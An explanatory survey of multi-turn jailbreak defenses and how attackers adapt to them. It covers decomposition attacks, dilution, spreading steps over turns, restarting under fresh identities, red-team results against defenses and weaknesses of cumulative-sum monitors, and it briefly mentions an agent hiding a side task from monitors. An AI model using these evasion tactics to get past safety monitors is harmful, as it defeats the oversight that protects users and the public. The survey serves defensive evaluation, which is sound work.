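# How multi-turn jailbreak defenses fare against attackers who adapt to them

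## What a conversation-level defense watches, and how an attacker can respond

Large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are programs trained on a very large body of text to answer written requests. The companies that run them train them to refuse requests for forbidden output, such as instructions for making weapons. A jailbreak is an attempt to get that output anyway by wording or arranging the requests differently. Many safeguards against jailbreaks judge one message at a time, or one message together with its reply. A conversation-level defense also considers earlier messages, because an attacker can spread a harmful request over many messages that each look harmless. Its protection depends a good deal on whether the attacker knows about it and adapts.

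### One message and the whole conversation

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant built on a language model and forbids it to disclose which office will close next year. An employee asks when the lease on the northern office runs out. Later she asks whether that office is hiring, and then where its equipment will go in the spring. A facilities manager might ask any of these questions, so a filter that checks one message at a time has no basis for blocking them, but the three answers together reveal the closure.

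*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) defines this pattern by three conditions: the conversation as a whole breaks the policy, a risk score computed from each turn alone stays below its threshold on every turn, and some other score that also uses the earlier turns reaches its threshold. The definition is a little generous to defenders because it excludes conversations that break the policy but that no history-based score can detect.

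The employee could go about this in two ways. In a multi-turn jailbreak, she chats about office closures in general, draws the assistant into speculation, and finally gets it to name the northern office, so the last reply contains the forbidden statement. According to *THRD* (2026), a paper on a defense of that name, earlier turns, including the model's own replies, can make a harmful answer progressively easier to get. In a decomposition attack, she asks only the three factual questions and draws the conclusion herself. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, noting that in a decomposition attack no single answer need be prohibited and the harm appears only when the answers are combined.

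A monitor is a separate program or model that reads the traffic and decides whether to allow or block it. It can still catch a multi-turn jailbreak by reading the last reply, but a decomposition attack has no such reply. Published test sets do not always separate the two kinds of attack. In the "fragmentation" sessions that Mishra and colleagues generated, the user's last turn asks the model to put the pieces together, so these sessions are closer to multi-turn jailbreaks than to decomposition attacks.

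### The parts of a defense

Conversation-level defenses differ in what they read. Some read only the user's requests. Sun and colleagues explain that such a monitor can finish before the model releases a word, whereas one that waits for the reply must either hold the text back or show the user a beginning that it cannot take back. But requests alone can mislead, and so can replies alone. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes attackers who got a model to answer in substitute words, so that the reply looked innocent to a filter that did not also have the request. The paper's remedy is a classifier that checks the reply, as the model writes it, against the conversation that led to it. The paper also adds a third source, the model's internal activations, which are the numbers the model computes on its way to each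 word. A small classifier called a linear probe turns a weighted sum of these numbers into a probability of harm. This takes almost no extra computation, because the model has already computed the numbers.

A defense can keep the full transcript and reread it at every turn, which loses nothing but gets slower and more expensive as the conversation grows. Or it can keep only a few running quantities. Mishra and colleagues track three: how far the conversation has moved from its original purpose, how many sensitive facts the model has disclosed about each person or organization, and whether the model's refusals have become rarer over its last few replies (six by default). The defense can't base later decisions on anything these quantities leave out.

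The accumulation unit is the set of requests that a defense treats as one history. The narrowest common choice is the session, a single conversation. A defense can also pool everything from one account. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, group transcripts from different accounts by similarity of content. The widest unit is all traffic. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, assume that requests arrive in one stream with no reliable account or address attached, and try to find related requests by meaning alone.

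Harm depends on who ends up with the answers, and none of these units quite captures that. If the employee asks one question and two colleagues who never speak to her ask the others, nobody learns of the closure. If all three accounts are hers, she learns of it, even though the service may receive exactly the same requests from the same accounts in both cases.

A defense also needs a threshold, the level of suspicion at which it acts. Researchers usually choose it by fixing either the share of general traffic the defense refuses or flags, or the share of harmful sessions it catches. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of several of their classifiers to refuse or flag 0.1% of the exchanges in WildChat, a collection of chats with AI systems, and then measured how well attackers did. Mishra and colleagues, in their main tests, set the threshold to catch 90% of harmful sessions and then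 counted false alarms.

Defenses can respond in different ways when the score crosses the threshold. The simplest response is to refuse the current request. Mishra and colleagues recommend starting with a warning and a question about the user's purpose, then adding confirmation steps, then switching to a stricter model, and finally ending the session. In Cunningham and colleagues' system, the first alarm only sends the exchange to a slower, more accurate classifier, so the first stage can tolerate many false alarms. In one version, about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. The choice of response also affects what an attacker learns, since she can infer from a refusal that something she did triggered the defense.

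### Two rates, and why each needs the other

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempted harmful goals that the attacker achieves under a stated budget and judge. Suppose an attacker tries each of 50 goals ten times and succeeds at least once on 6 of them. The ASR is 6/50, or 12%. If exactly one try succeeded for each of those 6 goals, the share of successful tries is only 6/500, or 1.2%, which makes the same results look much safer.

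Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement* how much the number of tries matters. If each try succeeds 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. They took 392 from a published comparison in which one attack method had 392 sampled answers per goal and the other had one.

ASR also depends on the judge, the person or program that decides whether an answer counts as harmful. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave identical model outputs to eight automatic judges. For one model's 520 answers, the judges' ASRs ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while a human annotator (one of the authors, working alone) arrived at 5.0%. The judge with the highest ASR counted 34 answers as harmful that the human did not, and 32 of those were refusals, most of which mentioned bombs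 or weapons. Defenses with an ASR of 3% in one paper and 6% in another may therefore be equally strong.

Attack success rate (ASR) is not simply 100% minus the detection rate. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) notes that some datasets label a conversation as a jailbreak when the user merely attempts one, while others do so only when the model complies. A monitor that flags 90% of attack conversations can also leave a high ASR if it flags them after the harmful reply.

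The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests or conversations that a defense flags or blocks. Even at a rate of 1%, a defense blocks 10,000 out of a million harmless conversations. If the same traffic also contains 100 attacks and the defense stops 90 of them, fewer than one in a hundred of the 10,090 blocked conversations is an attack.

A defense can reach an ASR of zero by refusing everything, or a false positive rate of zero by refusing nothing, so the two rates have to be read together. The simplest score from Mishra and colleagues, a weighted sum of their three quantities, flagged two-thirds of harmless sessions when its threshold was set to catch 90% of harmful sessions on the same topics. For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system flags 0.05% of a working product's traffic, down from 0.38% for its predecessor.

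It also matters which harmless users one counts. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on that predecessor, the classifiers blocked a further 3.4% of chemistry-related queries that the model itself had not refused. People who work with chemicals for honest reasons ask for some of the same things as people who do not. A matched benign request is a harmless user's request for the same capability that an attacker's request seeks, like the facilities manager's question about the lease. Sun and colleagues count such requests separately and write the overall rate as

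β = π · M + (1 − π) · B,

where π is the share of harmless requests that are matched, M the rate at which the defense blocks those, and B the rate at which it blocks all other harmless requests. Put in π = 1%, M = 30% and B = 0.1%. The overall rate β comes to about 0.4%, a figure that most operators would be happy to print, and yet the defense turns away almost a third of the people with a legitimate need for the capability. The limits Sun and colleagues set in their own experiments are 1% for M and 0.5% for B.

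In long conversations, a monitor's false positive rate per message is also easy to confuse with its rate per conversation. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of messages and its errors are independent, it will flag about 2% of harmless 20-message conversations (1 − 0.999²⁰). The errors probably are not independent, since a user with an unusual subject will set it off repeatedly, but the two rates still differ. Brown and colleagues use the stricter count, the share of benign conversations in which the monitor refuses anything at all.

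### Three responses open to an attacker

An attacker who expects the defense to use the conversation history can space out the attack, taking smaller steps over more turns so that no message, and if possible no running total, reaches the threshold. Lowering the threshold catches smaller steps but raises the false positive rate, because harmless conversations also wander and touch on sensitive matters. Slow accumulation is a problem even when the attacker isn't trying to hide it. Mishra and colleagues built artificial 30-turn trajectories to illustrate their score. Where the user gathers a forbidden procedure piece by piece, the score crossed the warning level of 0.45 only by turn 25, so an attacker who needs fewer turns could finish before the warning. Where the user gradually wears down the model's refusals, the score peaked at 0.17 over the 30 turns.

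Dilution targets the defense's memory by adding harmless turns so that the evidence of harm weighs less. If the defense averages over the conversation, every harmless turn pulls the average down. If it looks only at the last six replies, enough harmless turns push the revealing ones out of view. A running total that never decreases avoids this problem, but a harmless user who talks for long enough will also reach its threshold. Any form of forgetting that spares long harmless conversations gives an attacker something to exploit, and most designs have to forget something, if only to keep costs down.

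The attacker's remaining response is to restart in a new session or under a new identity. A monitor that keeps its history per session starts over when the attacker opens a new session, and one that keeps it per account starts over with a new account. A wider accumulation unit makes restarting less useful, but it also mixes more unrelated people, so the requests of several harmless users can add up to something that looks like an attack. Restarting sets back a multi-turn jailbreak more than a decomposition attack. In a multi-turn jailbreak, the attacker loses the context that had made the model more likely to comply and must rebuild it, whereas in a decomposition attack she needs little beyond the new identity, because she keeps the answers she already has and combines them elsewhere.

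An attacker can combine these responses freely. In Sun and colleagues' threat model, the attacker may send any request, including irrelevant padding, under any old or new identity, and may try again after a block.

### Fixed tests, adaptive tests and verdicts

A fixed test measures a defense against attacks written or generated without regard to that defense. It takes few resources, is easy to repeat, and shows whether the defense catches known kinds of attack. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows the defense or learns from its decisions, and changes the attack accordingly. In one experiment by Sun and colleagues, an attacker who learned only from allow and block decisions reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for one who kept to a fixed strategy.

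Adaptive tests vary widely in strength. Mishra and colleagues ran a weak one, applying three ready-made changes to their harmful sessions, including inserting harmless turns. They aimed these changes at their own signals, but the changes do not respond to anything the monitor does. Brown and colleagues gave testers full access to the workings of their monitor for two months and improved it as the testers found weaknesses. Who runs the test also matters, because authors know their system best but have little reason to keep attacking it once the results look good.

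These distinctions lead to three verdicts. A defense has *held* if an adaptive test found a low ASR at a stated false positive rate, and it matters whether its developers or outsiders ran that test. It is *broken* if an attacker removed most of its protection. It is *untested* if it has faced only fixed tests, however good the results. An untested defense may still be sound, and a defense that held did so against a particular attacker with a particular budget. For instance, if testers had to stay within one session, their results don't show whether the defense would stop an attacker who restarts under a fresh identity.

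## Fixed test sets compared with attackers who respond

Researchers used to test jailbreak defenses mostly with automated, single-message attacks. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested such defenses against people who could attack over several turns. The models in the study are small and old by now, but it was an early sign that a good score on standard attacks is little evidence that a defense will stop someone who reads the replies and tries again.

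### Human testers against four defenses

Li and colleagues, most of them at Scale AI, took 240 goals from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests for testing models. Experienced red teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, pursued each goal through an ordinary chat window. Each tester had 30 minutes per goal and could send any number of messages. If the first tester got only part of an answer, a second tester started from scratch, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected the result. A success counted only if a human reviewer and then OpenAI's GPT-4o both accepted it. For comparison, the team ran six automated single-message attacks at their default settings and counted the goals on which at least one of the six succeeded.

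All four defenses change the model itself (here Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta) rather than adding a monitor. RR and CYGNET disrupt the model's internal activations when it moves toward harmful output. LAT (latent adversarial training) disturbs those activations during training so that the model learns to behave well anyway. DERTA teaches the model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer.

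| Defense | ASR, human testers | ASR, any of six automated attacks | ASR, best single automated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% | 5.4% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 35.0% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% (developers' own tests) | 0% (developers' own tests) |

The abstract gives an attack success rate above 70% against defenses with reported single-digit rates. That description fits LAT and CYGNET, but human testers achieved only about half the goals against RR, and DERTA was already weak against the automated attacks.

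The study doesn't isolate the effect of conversation, because the human testers differed from the scripts in their inventiveness and the half hour they had, as well as in being able to use many turns. About 92% of their successes on HarmBench took more than one turn, but nobody asked them to try with only one message. Li and colleagues warn against reading the table as a one-to-one comparison. They also didn't measure these defenses' false positive rates, although some testers complained that the defended models refused harmless questions or answered them with gibberish.

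When a defense acts in the middle of a conversation, its measured ASR can depend on whether testers may continue after a detection. CYGNET's public chat site ended the conversation once the defense detected harmful content, but the programming interface that the testers used let them carry on. Li and colleagues counted only successes from before the first detection, which gave 169 of 240 goals, an ASR of 70.4%. When they also counted later successes, the total rose by 17 goals and the ASR rose to 77.5%.

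The team published 537 of the successful conversations, with 2,912 user messages, as a dataset. It contains no failed attempts, so readers can't tell from it how often the testers failed. Replaying the conversations against a new defense is a fixed test, because the testers wrote each message in response to a different model.

### Attacks built for the defense

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defenses, choosing for each the method they thought most likely to work and using a lot of computation. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. The defenses included added instructions, special training, separate filters and hidden checks. Many of them target prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in text that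 the model reads for a user, rather than jailbreaks by the user.

One of the 12, Circuit Breakers, comes from the same paper as RR in the table above. Nasr and colleagues report an ASR of 100% against it on HarmBench. On the same benchmark, Li and colleagues' human testers reached 51.7%, and their six automated attacks together reached 8.3%. The two teams' setups probably differ in more than the attacker, so their figures are only roughly comparable. Still, the 8.3% figure alone would badly understate how vulnerable the defense is.

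An automated attack on a defense that relied on a hidden check succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the defense and 95% of the time when the attacker knew its paper and implementation.

Nasr and colleagues conclude from this that anyone evaluating a defense should assume the attacker knows its design, build attacks for that design, and not keep the attacker's budget artificially low. Evaluators should use human attackers as well as automated ones. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded on 69%, while participants in a public competition with over 500 entrants together succeeded on all of them. Evaluators should also check automated judges by hand, since an attack can fool the judge as well as the defense, and make the defense easy for outsiders to attack. Passing these tests shows only that a defense resisted the attacks tried so far.

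One objection is that this standard ignores how much effort it takes to break each defense. Nasr and colleagues say they did not study this, and they grant that filters stop some unsophisticated attackers. The objection is stronger for conversation-level defenses than for the 12 in the paper. An attacker can keep searching against a defense that judges each attempt separately, because a failed attempt uses only computation. If the defense pools an account's history, each blocked attempt may add to the evidence against that account, so a long search may require new accounts. This advantage is hypothetical until someone tests a history-keeping defense with a comparable search.

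### Fifteen rounds against a defender without memory

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, ICML 2026) is a benchmark that measures how much an attacker gains from each further attempt. In each of its 21 scenarios, a language model does office or software work and an attacker controls part of its input. In one, the model scores a company's suppliers, and the attacker, who controls one answer on a supplier's questionnaire, wins if that supplier gets at least 70 points. A program checks the output for a violation, so the main results don't depend on a judge's opinion.

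The attacker is itself a language model. It has up to 15 rounds, and after each one it reads the defender's reply and the checker's feedback before it writes the next attempt. The defender keeps no memory, so every round is a new session for it. This is the restarting attacker of the previous section. Three models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, played both roles in 945 contests. Jain and colleagues then scored the same records as if the contests had stopped earlier:

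| Rounds counted | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

A test that stopped after one round would have found almost nothing. The rates were still rising at round 15, when the researchers stopped to save computation, so the last row does not show the maximum rates. The abstract on the conference page for the paper by Jain and colleagues gives slightly higher final figures, 8.3% to 19.0%.

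Part of the rise could come from having more tries. To check this, Jain and colleagues ran three scenarios with two kinds of attacker, each allowed 15 attempts. Attackers who could read their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, and attackers who could read neither won none. With only 36 contests per group, the second group's true success rate could be as high as about 10%, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. In these scenarios, the attackers succeeded by learning from the replies.

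In a further experiment, the defender could remember earlier rounds, and ASR fell from 57.4% (31 of 54) to 31.5% (17 of 54). Nearly all of the improvement came from one of the three tasks, extracting action items from a meeting transcript, where the attacker's wins fell from 13 of 18 to 1. Wins fell only from 13 to 11 when the model had to protect another user's secret, and stayed at 5 when it had to resist forged reviewer scores for a conference paper. ASR also returns to 57.4% if the attacker restarts in a new session.

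Jain and colleagues also replayed 62 successful attack sequences from the benchmark, word for word, against all three models. The sequences worked in 67.2% of trials against the model on which the attacker had found them, and in 11.8% of trials against the other two. Sequences found on GPT-5.4 worked against Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, but those found on Gemini worked against GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114. A new defense can therefore look strong against a collection of old attacks partly because the attackers developed them against a different target.

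### Turns, retries and the budget

It is unclear how much of a multi-turn jailbreak's success comes from the conversation itself and how much from the extra chances it gives the attacker. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, conversations succeeded more often than single messages when each had one attempt. But a six-turn attempt uses six messages, enough for six single-message attempts.

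Whether single messages or conversations are the more effective attack can depend on whether the attacker's budget counts attempts or messages. Suppose a single message succeeds 2% of the time, a six-message conversation succeeds 10% of the time, and attempts are independent. An attacker then has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once with ten single messages (1 − 0.98¹⁰) and a 65% chance with ten conversations (1 − 0.9¹⁰). But the ten conversations contain 60 messages, and 60 single messages would give the attacker a 70% chance (1 − 0.98⁶⁰).

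Real attempts are not independent, and Jain and colleagues' comparison suggests that blind repetition can be much less effective than this arithmetic implies. However, they tested agent scenarios in which a program checked for one particular output. Repetition may work better for getting a chat model to answer a prohibited question, since the model's replies vary at random between tries.

An evaluation should state the number of attempts, the number of messages in each, and whether the attacker could read earlier replies. It should also include a control in which the attacker spends the same number of messages on separate single-message attempts. Without that control, a defense might get credit for stopping multi-turn attacks when a simple limit on retries would have worked as well. If a monitor resets with every session, an attacker can retry without limit, so the attack success rate measured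 over one session per goal is a lower bound on what a patient attacker would achieve.

### Why rates from different papers do not form a ranking

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, found that models are hard to compare because organizations test safety with different protocols, assumptions about the attacker, attempt budgets and judges. According to *MT-JailBench* (2026), an attack may have a higher ASR only because it used a larger search budget. Nasr and colleagues warn that their 12 results are not comparable with one another because they followed each original paper's test procedure. Jain and colleagues varied these conditions while keeping the same models, and their data show how large the effect can be.

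A benchmark's choice of attack goals can change which model it ranks as safer. In a larger run on selected scenarios, the attacker extracted the other user's secret from Opus in 38 of 60 contests and from Gemini in 12. In the scenario with the forged reviewer scores, it beat Gemini in 47 of 60 contests and Opus in none.

Limits on turns or rounds have a similar but smaller effect. GPT-5.4 had a slightly lower ASR than Opus after ten rounds and a slightly higher one after 15. Both differences could be due to chance, but a paper that reported only one of them could easily have presented it as a ranking.

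The choice of scoring rule affects the results even when a program does the scoring. Jain and colleagues' main rule checked for the violation mostly in particular fields of the output, while a broader rule also checked the rest of the text, including refusals. Under the main rule, attackers beat Opus in 25 of 315 contests and GPT-5.4 in 30. Under the broader rule, they beat Opus in 48 and GPT-5.4 in 34. The broader rule also counts cases in which the model merely repeated something the attacker had supplied, so neither rule is clearly the right one.

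Finally, papers differ in what a reset does. The defender's memory made a difference of 26 percentage points in Jain and colleagues' experiment, and CYGNET's ASR differed by 7 points depending on whether the conversation continued after a detection. Papers on conversation-level defenses often don't state these rules. Differences within one experiment are somewhat trustworthy where the researchers changed one thing and kept the rest fixed, but an ASR of 5% in one paper can't be reliably compared with 10% in another.

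### Two strong scores and what lies behind them

*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, from the security company Zscaler, reports an F1 score of 0.94. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall (the share of attacks caught) and precision (the share of alarms that are correct). The detector computes a numerical summary of each message separately. A second, smaller network then compares the summaries and can also use individual words from any message. This takes much less computation than processing the whole transcript at once, but the detector uses only the latest 24 messages.

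The defense caught 92.1% of the attacks in a benchmark of 14,038 conversations and wrongly flagged 2.8% of the harmless conversations. The benchmark includes conversations with a single harmful message among many harmless ones, and others that escalate slowly over up to 32 turns. Claude Opus 4.7, used as a rival classifier, caught 78.3% and wrongly flagged 5.8%. When the researchers replaced the defense's second network with a plain average over the messages, it caught 75.6% and wrongly flagged 4.6%. This is some evidence that diluting harmful messages with harmless ones weakens a defense that averages.

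The attacks in the benchmark were fixed before the detector read them. The paper's formal description allows an attacker who chooses each message based on the model's replies, but not one who learns from the detector's decisions, and the experiments include neither. The Zscaler team leaves adaptive attacks to future work, so the detector has not been tested against attackers who adapt to it. Its F1 also depends on the share of conversations that are attacks, which is 42% in the benchmark. If that share were 1% and both error rates stayed the same, precision would fall to about 25% and F1 to 0.39.

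*CivicShield* (Patil, 2026) proposes seven layers of defense for government chatbots, including one that tracks the state of the conversation, and evaluates four of them in simulation. On 1,436 scenarios, the four layers together detected 72.9% of the attacks, with a false positive rate of 13.8%. Patil also reports an "effective" false positive rate of 2.9%, which the system reaches by flagging some suspicious requests instead of blocking them, and 100% detection of two kinds of gradual multi-turn attack. The perfect score covers only a small part of the evaluation, since 1,066 of the scenarios are single requests from HarmBench and two other public collections. Detection was also lower on outside collections than on scenarios Patil wrote: 71.2% against 76.7% for HarmBench, and 47.0% against 70.0% for JailbreakBench. Patil takes this drop as an argument for independent benchmarks.

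Patil lists adaptive attacks as part of the proposed evaluation method, but these headline figures come from prepared scenarios, so CivicShield counts as untested against adaptive attacks. Patil's case for it is that an attack must get past every layer, so the layers' failure rates multiply. Even allowing for some correlation between layers, Patil expects attacks to succeed 10 to 100 times less often than against a single layer. But in the simulation, four layers together missed 27% of attacks. If they were independent, each would have to miss about 72% alone, so either the layers are individually weak or they tend to miss the same attacks. Patil argues that layers borrowed from different fields will fail on different inputs. But an attacker who can try variations against the whole system searches for the inputs that every layer misses, and Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still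 got through several filters combined.

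## Monitors that add up risk turn by turn

To catch a decomposition attack, a monitor can have a language model reread all the requests whenever a new one arrives, or it can score each turn separately and keep a running total. Results for one method are weak evidence about the other.

### Rereading the requests after every turn

*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (Yueh-Han, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor based on a language model. After each request, the model rereads everything the user has asked so far and estimates the probability that the requests serve a harmful goal. The system halts the conversation if the estimate reaches a threshold tuned on validation data. The aim is to stop a harmful sequence no later than the request that puts the harmful result within reach, without interrupting harmless ones.

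Their dataset, DecomposedHarm, includes a part on agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks. For this part, the team split each task in AgentHarm, a public collection of harmful agent tasks, into requests that look harmless alone, and people checked the splits. This part has 582 harmful sequences and 583 harmless ones. The harmful sequences run from three to thirteen requests, with a median of seven, and a label marks the request at which the goal becomes achievable.

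Yueh-Han and colleagues report a defense success rate of 93% on DecomposedHarm, roughly the share of attacks that the monitor stops. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) quote that figure in *Breaking the Assumptions* beside much worse results of their own, discussed below. Yueh-Han and colleagues also inserted random harmless tasks between the harmful ones, a simple form of dilution, and found that this made the harm harder to recognize. This was still a fixed test, because the insertions did not respond to the monitor.

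In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) independently retested the monitor's prompts. They turned the 1,165 sequences into full transcripts, using Google's open model Gemma 4 to write the agent's replies and simulate its tools. They also made a second version of each harmful transcript with harmless requests inserted at random. Then they ran the nine prompts from Yueh-Han and colleagues' paper alongside their own monitors.

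They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful transcript higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor would reach 1. With Gemma as the monitor, the plainest original prompt reached 0.945, and a version that asks for step-by-step reasoning reached 0.958. The Oxford team's own sequential monitor, which reads the agent's replies as well as the requests, reached 0.960. With thresholds chosen so that at most 10% of harmless transcripts triggered an alarm, each monitor flagged 94% to 96% of the harmful ones. The monitors separate harmful from harmless transcripts well, but few services could act on alarms from a tenth of their harmless conversations.

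Pramod and colleagues also measured when the first alarm came. They defined a harm window that opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when a tool call accomplishes the goal. In the median decomposition transcript, this window is ten messages long. The first alarm fell inside the window in only 14% of harmful transcripts with the plain original prompt and 26% with the step-by-step version. Nearly all the other first alarms came too early.

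I would not hold this too heavily against the monitor.

 

An early alarm still stops the attack, and Yueh-Han and colleagues' scoring gives full credit for any alarm at or before the labeled request. Many of the Oxford monitor's early alarms came on the user's message just before the window opened. Early alarms would also flag harmless users who take the same preparatory steps, and the 10% budget already counts some of them. More awkwardly, when the agent declined a harmful request, the Oxford team's sequential monitor gave the refusal itself a suspicion score between 8.0 and 9.3 out of 10 with all but the smallest model they tried as a monitor.

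A monitor's accuracy also depends on what it is asked to judge. On transcripts of prompt injection, the Oxford sequential monitor had an AUC of 0.52 when it judged the intent behind the tasks. The harmless transcripts contained the same planted instructions, which the agent had ignored, so content alone did little to distinguish them from the harmful ones. When the monitor judged the agent's current action instead, the AUC rose to 0.985, and it fell by only 0.008 on decomposition attacks.

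Pramod and colleagues caution that good results on their benchmark don't measure performance against an intentional adversary. All of these results come from prepared sequences, so Yueh-Han and colleagues' monitor has not been tested against attackers who adapt to it.

### The cumulative-sum rule

The standard way to keep a running total is the cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for detecting a change in a stream of measurements. Each turn *i* contributes an increment *l*, positive if the turn looks more like an attack and negative if it looks more like ordinary use. The total *G* starts at zero and follows

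G_i = max(0, G_(i−1) + l_i),

and the monitor raises an alarm the first time G_i reaches a threshold *h*.

In the textbook version, the increment is a log-likelihood ratio. The defender scores a turn, estimates how common that score is among harmful turns and among harmless ones, and takes the logarithm of the ratio. A score three times as common among harmful turns contributes log 3, about 1.1, and one three times as common among harmless turns contributes −1.1. Because adding logarithms multiplies the ratios, reaching a threshold of 3 means that some recent run of turns is about 20 times as likely under an attack as under ordinary use (e³ ≈ 20), if the turns are independent.

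With h = 3, a short attack might go like this:

| Turn | Increment | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 3.5 (alarm) |

No single turn comes near the threshold, but the running total crosses it at turn 4. In a harmless conversation with increments of −0.5, −0.4, −0.6 and −0.5, the total stays at zero. An unusual harmless turn may raise it, but the next few turns bring it back down.

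Because the total cannot go below zero, a long innocent opening doesn't help the attacker. Twenty harmless turns at −0.5 would leave a plain sum at −10, and the attack would then have to add 13 points to reach the threshold instead of 3. The rule is weaker against harmless turns placed between the harmful ones. With one turn at −0.5 between each pair of harmful turns in the table, the total goes 0, 0.8, 0.3, 1.5, 1.0, 2.5 and never triggers an alarm. A long harmless stretch returns the total to zero, as does switching to a new identity, a problem that a later section covers.

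The rule is popular partly because Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that, as false alarms become very rare, no other rule with the same false alarm rate has a meaningfully shorter worst-case delay. The theorem assumes that the increments average below zero on harmless turns and above zero once the attack begins. The defender can arrange this by subtracting a number between the average scores of harmless and harmful turns, but only if harmful turns score higher on average. If they don't, no choice of subtracted number or threshold will help.

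Even when the premise holds, a smaller gap means slower detection. An attack whose turns contribute 0.75 on average reaches a threshold of 3 in about four turns, while one whose turns contribute 0.1 needs about thirty. The defender's estimates also come from past attacks. If an attacker words each turn as a harmless user would, the turns get harmless scores and the average increment falls below zero, however carefully the defender computed the ratio. The theorem's guarantee doesn't cover attackers who can control their scores in this way.

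### An audit on six open-weight models

Pratap and colleagues tested whether the premise holds in an August 2026 audit of six open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 14 to 35 billion parameters each. They ran each model on 1,000 four-turn conversations that spread a harmful request over the turns. The team wrote some of the prompts and took the rest from public sources such as forums, code repositories and research datasets. Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 3 labeled the replies as harmful or not, and three people checked a subset of its labels.

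According to Pratap and colleagues, the paper by Yueh-Han and colleagues does not specify how to combine evidence from successive turns into a decision to halt. The auditors therefore used the cumulative-sum rule and tuned its threshold to a fixed limit on false alarms.

| Model | Conversations with an alarm | Conversations jailbroken |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 26.8% | 21.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 17.9% | 34.9% |
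| Granite 4.1 30B | 17.6% | 59.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 12.7% | 75.7% |
| Phi-4 14B | 7.3% | 56.1% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.6% | 5.0% |
| All | 13.8% | 42.1% |

The monitor raised an alarm in 306 of 2,526 successful jailbreaks, a recall of 12.11%. It also raised an alarm in 523 of the 3,474 conversations that did not end in a jailbreak, which the auditors report as a false positive rate of 15.1%. Successful attacks were therefore slightly less likely to set off the monitor than the other conversations. The auditors conclude that the premise fails because each turn looks polite and harmless, so the increments do not push the total upward and it stays near zero.

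The 15.1% is hard to interpret because all 6,000 conversations appear to be attack attempts. A "clean" conversation is then one in which the attack failed, and an alarm there doesn't mean a harmless user was turned away. The figure may also understate how well the monitor tells attacks from ordinary traffic. Clumsy, openly harmful attacks tend to trigger both a refusal from the model and an alarm from the monitor, while subtle ones tend to trigger neither, and that alone would put more alarms among the failed attacks. Gemma, with few jailbreaks and many alarms, fits this pattern, but OLMo, with very few of either, doesn't. These problems don't affect the recall, which is very low.

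The recall is limited evidence about the original monitor because the auditors supplied the accumulation rule and took the increments from a turn-by-turn scorer. Half of the runs used a keyword scorer, which cannot detect a harmful aim expressed in other words, and the other half used a language model. The audit pools the two halves, and Pratap and colleagues call reporting them separately the most important follow-up. They also ran no multi-turn attacks without the monitor, so the audit doesn't show how many jailbreaks the monitor prevented, if any.

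They attribute the gap between 93% and 12% to the attacks, because the requests in DecomposedHarm were individually more suspicious than the role-play prompts in public circulation. That may be right, but the audit changed the attacks, the scorer and the decision rule all at once, and Pramod and colleagues found that the original prompts still work well on the original data when a model reads all the requests together. Running those prompts on the audit's conversations would largely settle the question.

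A turn-by-turn scorer may also miss decomposition attacks. The employee's three questions about the northern office would each get a harmless score, so their total would be harmless too. Adding up scores can capture weak evidence that is present in each turn, but in a clean decomposition attack the evidence may appear only when the turns are read together.

Rereading isn't always better. Pramod and colleagues cite work by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland (2026), in which a coding agent spread a hidden side task over several code changes. Monitors that were only given more of the history missed it, and the only one that caught it kept track of the growing suspicion. A language model given a long record can overlook signs that an explicit tally would keep, as long as the individual steps look at least slightly odd.

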